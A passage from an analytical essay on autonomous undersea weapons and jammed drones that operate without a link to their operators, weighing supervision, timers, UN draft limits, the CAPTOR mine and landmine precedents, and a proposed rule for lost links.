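|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow target type | Weapon | Survives | Survives |
| Limits on area and time | Weapon | Survive, but depend on the weapon's own navigation and clock | Survive, but jamming may disrupt navigation too |
| Shutting down or self-destructing outside set limits | Weapon | Survives | Survives, but an enemy may learn to trigger it |
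| Exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | Environment | Survive, but nobody can tell the weapon that a ship has ignored them | The same, until contact returns |
| Watching, vetoing and recalling | Supervision | Lost | Lost until contact returns |

Jamming can weaken both an operator's control of a drone and the limits on where it operates. The Ukrainian jammers disrupt drones' navigation as well as their links to operators, and a drone that cannot determine its position cannot reliably stay inside its permitted area. Submerged vehicles' navigation also drifts, but the error builds up gradually and users can allow for it in advance.

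The study gives some support to unsupervised weapons at sea. It accepts that a user activating a weapon may sometimes assume that everything matching the weapon's target profile will be a lawful target. This can be reasonable if the profile covers only objects that are military by nature, and the study's examples include naval vessels. A bridge, by contrast, is a military target only in certain circumstances, so someone has to keep checking. The argument for unsupervised weapons works only if the weapon can recognise a warship, and many influence mines cannot.

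Boulanin and colleagues still expect most uses of autonomous weapons to require all three kinds of control. They consider supervision necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" settings. Where one kind is hard to apply, users must rely more on the others, so those who expect jamming should set tighter limits on targets and add fail-safe mechanisms before launch. This applies more strongly under water, where the user may know that supervision will be unavailable for the entire mission.

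The study also states that people directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons. Influence mines are an exception, and so are landmines, which the study itself describes as crude autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise. This gap is unfortunate because mines provide much of the evidence about how well the other two kinds of control work on their own.

Losing supervision may matter less than it seems, because people are poor at watching machines that rarely need intervention. The study's example is the American Patriot air defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. A commander described the task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone supervising a moored capsule might wait months before having to act. An alarm could call them to the screen, but they would then have to understand an unfamiliar situation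 quickly.

Most of the limits in the UN expert group's draft of December 2025, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), could also work without a link. The draft calls for limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. A capsule that holds one torpedo meets the limit on the number of attacks because it can fire only once. The draft also requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A mine with a timer that deactivates it could therefore comply. If negotiators changed "and/or" to "and", a weapon that nobody could contact could not comply. The later text that the group agreed on in September 2026 may treat this point differently.

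### How long instructions stay valid

Limits set before release rest on a forecast, and the forecast becomes less reliable as time passes. The following example is invented. Suppose that on any given day there is a 0.5% chance of a change that would make the user want to call off the attack, such as a ceasefire, new orders or the arrival of neutral ships. If the chance is the same every day, the probability of at least one such change in *t* days is

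1 − (1 − 0.005)^t

| Time without contact | Chance that orders or circumstances have changed |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes, for a torpedo run | 0.005% |
| 1 hour, the 1907 limit for drifting mines | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 14% |
| 90 days | 36% |

None of these weapons has a link, yet the risk after 90 days is about 7,000 times the risk after 15 minutes. Knowing that a weapon has no link is therefore little help in judging the danger unless one also knows how long the weapon stays active.

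An occasional link does not remove the difference. Suppose a UUV spends 90 days at sea and collects new orders once a day. Just before each contact, its instructions are a day old and have a 0.5% chance of being out of date. That is far below the 36% chance after 90 days without contact, but it is still nearly 100 times the risk for a torpedo with no link. The risk depends on the time since the weapon last received instructions, and a link reduces it by keeping that time short.

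The formula can also help set a mine's shutdown timer. To keep the chance of a change below 1%, the mine would have to shut down after about two days, while a limit of 5% would allow about ten. A commander who wanted the minefield to last three months would have to accept a much higher risk, replace the mines repeatedly or provide some way to contact them.

A wrong attack is less likely than these figures, because a vessel still has to come within reach of the weapon. The daily chance would also vary in a real war. It might be many times higher while governments were negotiating a ceasefire, and a mine already on the seabed could not adjust for that.

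Short missions are not always safe, because some surroundings change much faster than political orders do. In another invented case, if the chance of a civilian walking up to a target on a busy street is 5% each minute, the chance of it happening at least once in 15 minutes is 54%. A torpedo's short run is reassuring partly because conditions in open water usually change slowly. A drone out of contact for 15 minutes over a town may need supervision far more.

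### UNIDIR's question about CAPTOR

In its 2015 paper, UNIDIR contrasted the strict rules on drifting mines with the lack of concern about human control of CAPTOR. It asked whether CAPTOR's limited mobility explained this lack of concern, but did not answer the question.

CAPTOR probably escaped protest partly because it was anchored. An anchored weapon endangers roughly the same water throughout its life, so ships can avoid the area if they know about it, and the navy is more likely to find the weapon again. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because landmines do not move either, and most governments have banned the anti-personnel kind. Landmines injured civilians where journalists and aid workers could see the results, while CAPTOR threatened only submarines and never proved itself in combat. The lack of protest may therefore show only that nobody was hurt, which is weak evidence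 that people accept machines choosing targets.

UNIDIR also questioned the common view that the sea is a low-risk place to introduce autonomous weapons because it is "uncluttered". It compared the oceans to outer space, which is mostly empty but crowded in the most useful orbits. Navies likewise want to operate in some of the busiest or most disputed waters, such as the Red Sea and those around contested islands in the South and East China Seas. Uncrewed vehicles will add to the traffic.

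New vehicles may also appear faster than navies can record their acoustic signatures. Even a familiar ship can sound different after its machinery wears or a shipyard refits it. A capsule could therefore have valid orders but an outdated signature library. A shorter timer would reduce both problems, but a one-word recall signal would not update the library.

UNIDIR warned that if an autonomous weapon accidentally struck another country's military vessel in peacetime or during a crisis, that country might retaliate and start a wider conflict. Less capable countries might also build cruder versions of an advanced navy's weapons, so judging all such weapons by those with the best classifiers would be unwise.

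The paper distinguishes impossible communication from unwanted communication, which complicates the comparison with jamming. Ukrainian soldiers sent false commands to Russian drones, which shows that an open channel can be dangerous, but a silent weapon cannot report tampering. UNIDIR suggested that the greatest strategic advantage of these weapons might also be the greatest cause for concern.

A rule that permitted autonomy only where communication was impossible would exclude weapons that are silent by choice. Navies would then have an incentive to claim that chosen silence was unavoidable, and outsiders would find that claim hard to check. If the rule also covered silence by choice, it would be much broader than it first appeared. The commander of a drone unit could order radio silence to avoid detection and claim the same freedom as a navy laying mines, even though the unit's radios worked.

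### Arguments for and against the precedent

Homing torpedoes are the best evidence that people can control a weapon without a link. Since the 1940s crews have relied on straight initial runs, depth limits and search areas, much as governments relied on advance orders to submarine captains. Homing torpedoes have caused no humanitarian disaster comparable to that of landmines. The evidence is limited, however, because submarines have rarely fired torpedoes in combat since 1945, and most of the experience with modern seekers comes from exercises, where navies can keep other vessels away.

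This record fits the position of the United States and Russia, which oppose new binding rules because they say existing law is enough, according to Al-Monitor (2026). If attackers' existing duties have been adequate for torpedoes, they might also be adequate for other weapons that operate out of contact.

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN talks, reported that other participants want new rules to close gaps in accountability. Existing law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. When a torpedo is fired at a chosen ship, investigators can usually ask the crew what they knew and why they fired. With a mine, the people responsible may be hard to identify, as in the Corfu Channel case, or may have made a decision months before the explosion that was reasonable at the time. So existing law works best for undersea weapons that stay active for the shortest time.

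Two favourable conditions at sea are largely missing on land. A submarine in deep water is almost always a military vessel, and civilians are seldom near it. On land, soldiers and civilians may drive the same kinds of vehicle and walk the same roads. In the earlier formula for wrong releases, a town would have many more non-targets (N) and probably a higher rate of mistakes (f).

A person's legal status can also change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian who takes part in the fighting can become one. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people are likely to need supervision in every situation. They allow that some weapons aimed at objects might not need it, if the other controls make it sufficiently certain that no protected people or objects are at risk.

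Armies have already tried to control unsupervised weapons on land through rules and physical precautions. They put up signs and fences around minefields, but these did not protect civilians adequately. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025) also considers the early international rules on landmines largely insufficient. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty then banned anti-personnel mines. By Bell's count, 164 countries have adopted it, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

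The comparison with landmines somewhat overstates the danger of drones. A landmine cannot tell a soldier from a child and may stay dangerous for decades, whereas a small drone has a camera and a battery that soon runs out. A jammed drone may be active for no longer than a torpedo, but it can operate among the same people that a landmine endangers. A timer would prevent it from remaining dangerous after the war but would not help it recognise civilians during its flight.

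Bell, a US Army colonel, also cites submarine warfare as a warning, because Germany in the First World War and the United States in the Second abandoned restraints on attacking merchant ships when they believed military necessity required it. Permission to use autonomy only when a link fails could widen under similar pressure. Equipment can spread from one setting to another without such pressure. UNIDIR noted that engineers had adapted Aegis, a highly automated missile defence system for ships, for use on land, and that armed forces began arming surveillance drones within years of developing them.

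### A rule for lost links

Bell proposes that an autonomous weapon should not attack after it loses communication, except in specific situations that commanders have examined and programmed beforehand, within tight limits on place and time. It would also need a fail-safe, such as returning to base or deactivating itself. The commander would carry greater responsibility for keeping the weapon's instructions lawful, and might allow it more autonomy on the open sea than in a city.

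This rule suits a jammed drone reasonably well. An enemy could exploit it, as the Ukrainian unit does when it makes drones turn back, but this would usually mean only a failed mission or a lost drone. Military leaders might find that unacceptable if jamming stopped most of their attacks. They would then have good reason to buy fibre-optic drones, although these would not solve the problem at long range.

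The same rule would not work for most mines. A mine that was barred from exploding while out of contact would never explode, so a navy would have to treat every minefield as an exception. If governments wrote the exceptions broadly enough to include ordinary minefields, an army could try to use them for jammed drones as well. Separate rules would be safer, with a presumption against attack when a working link fails and strict limits on time, area and targets when no link was ever available.

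Accepting some autonomous weapons under water therefore does not justify accepting them wherever links fail. The case for an autonomous undersea weapon is strongest when its instructions are recent, its sensors can recognise a military target and few other vessels are nearby. A jammed drone could meet similar conditions if it lost contact a few seconds before hitting a tank that its operator had chosen in an empty field, but not if it lost contact over a town and began to search for fighters.

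Some undersea weapons would fail the same test. An XLUUV that waited outside a commercial port for three months, unable to receive new orders, would have outdated instructions and be surrounded by civilian ships. Seawater blocking its radio would not make either problem less serious.
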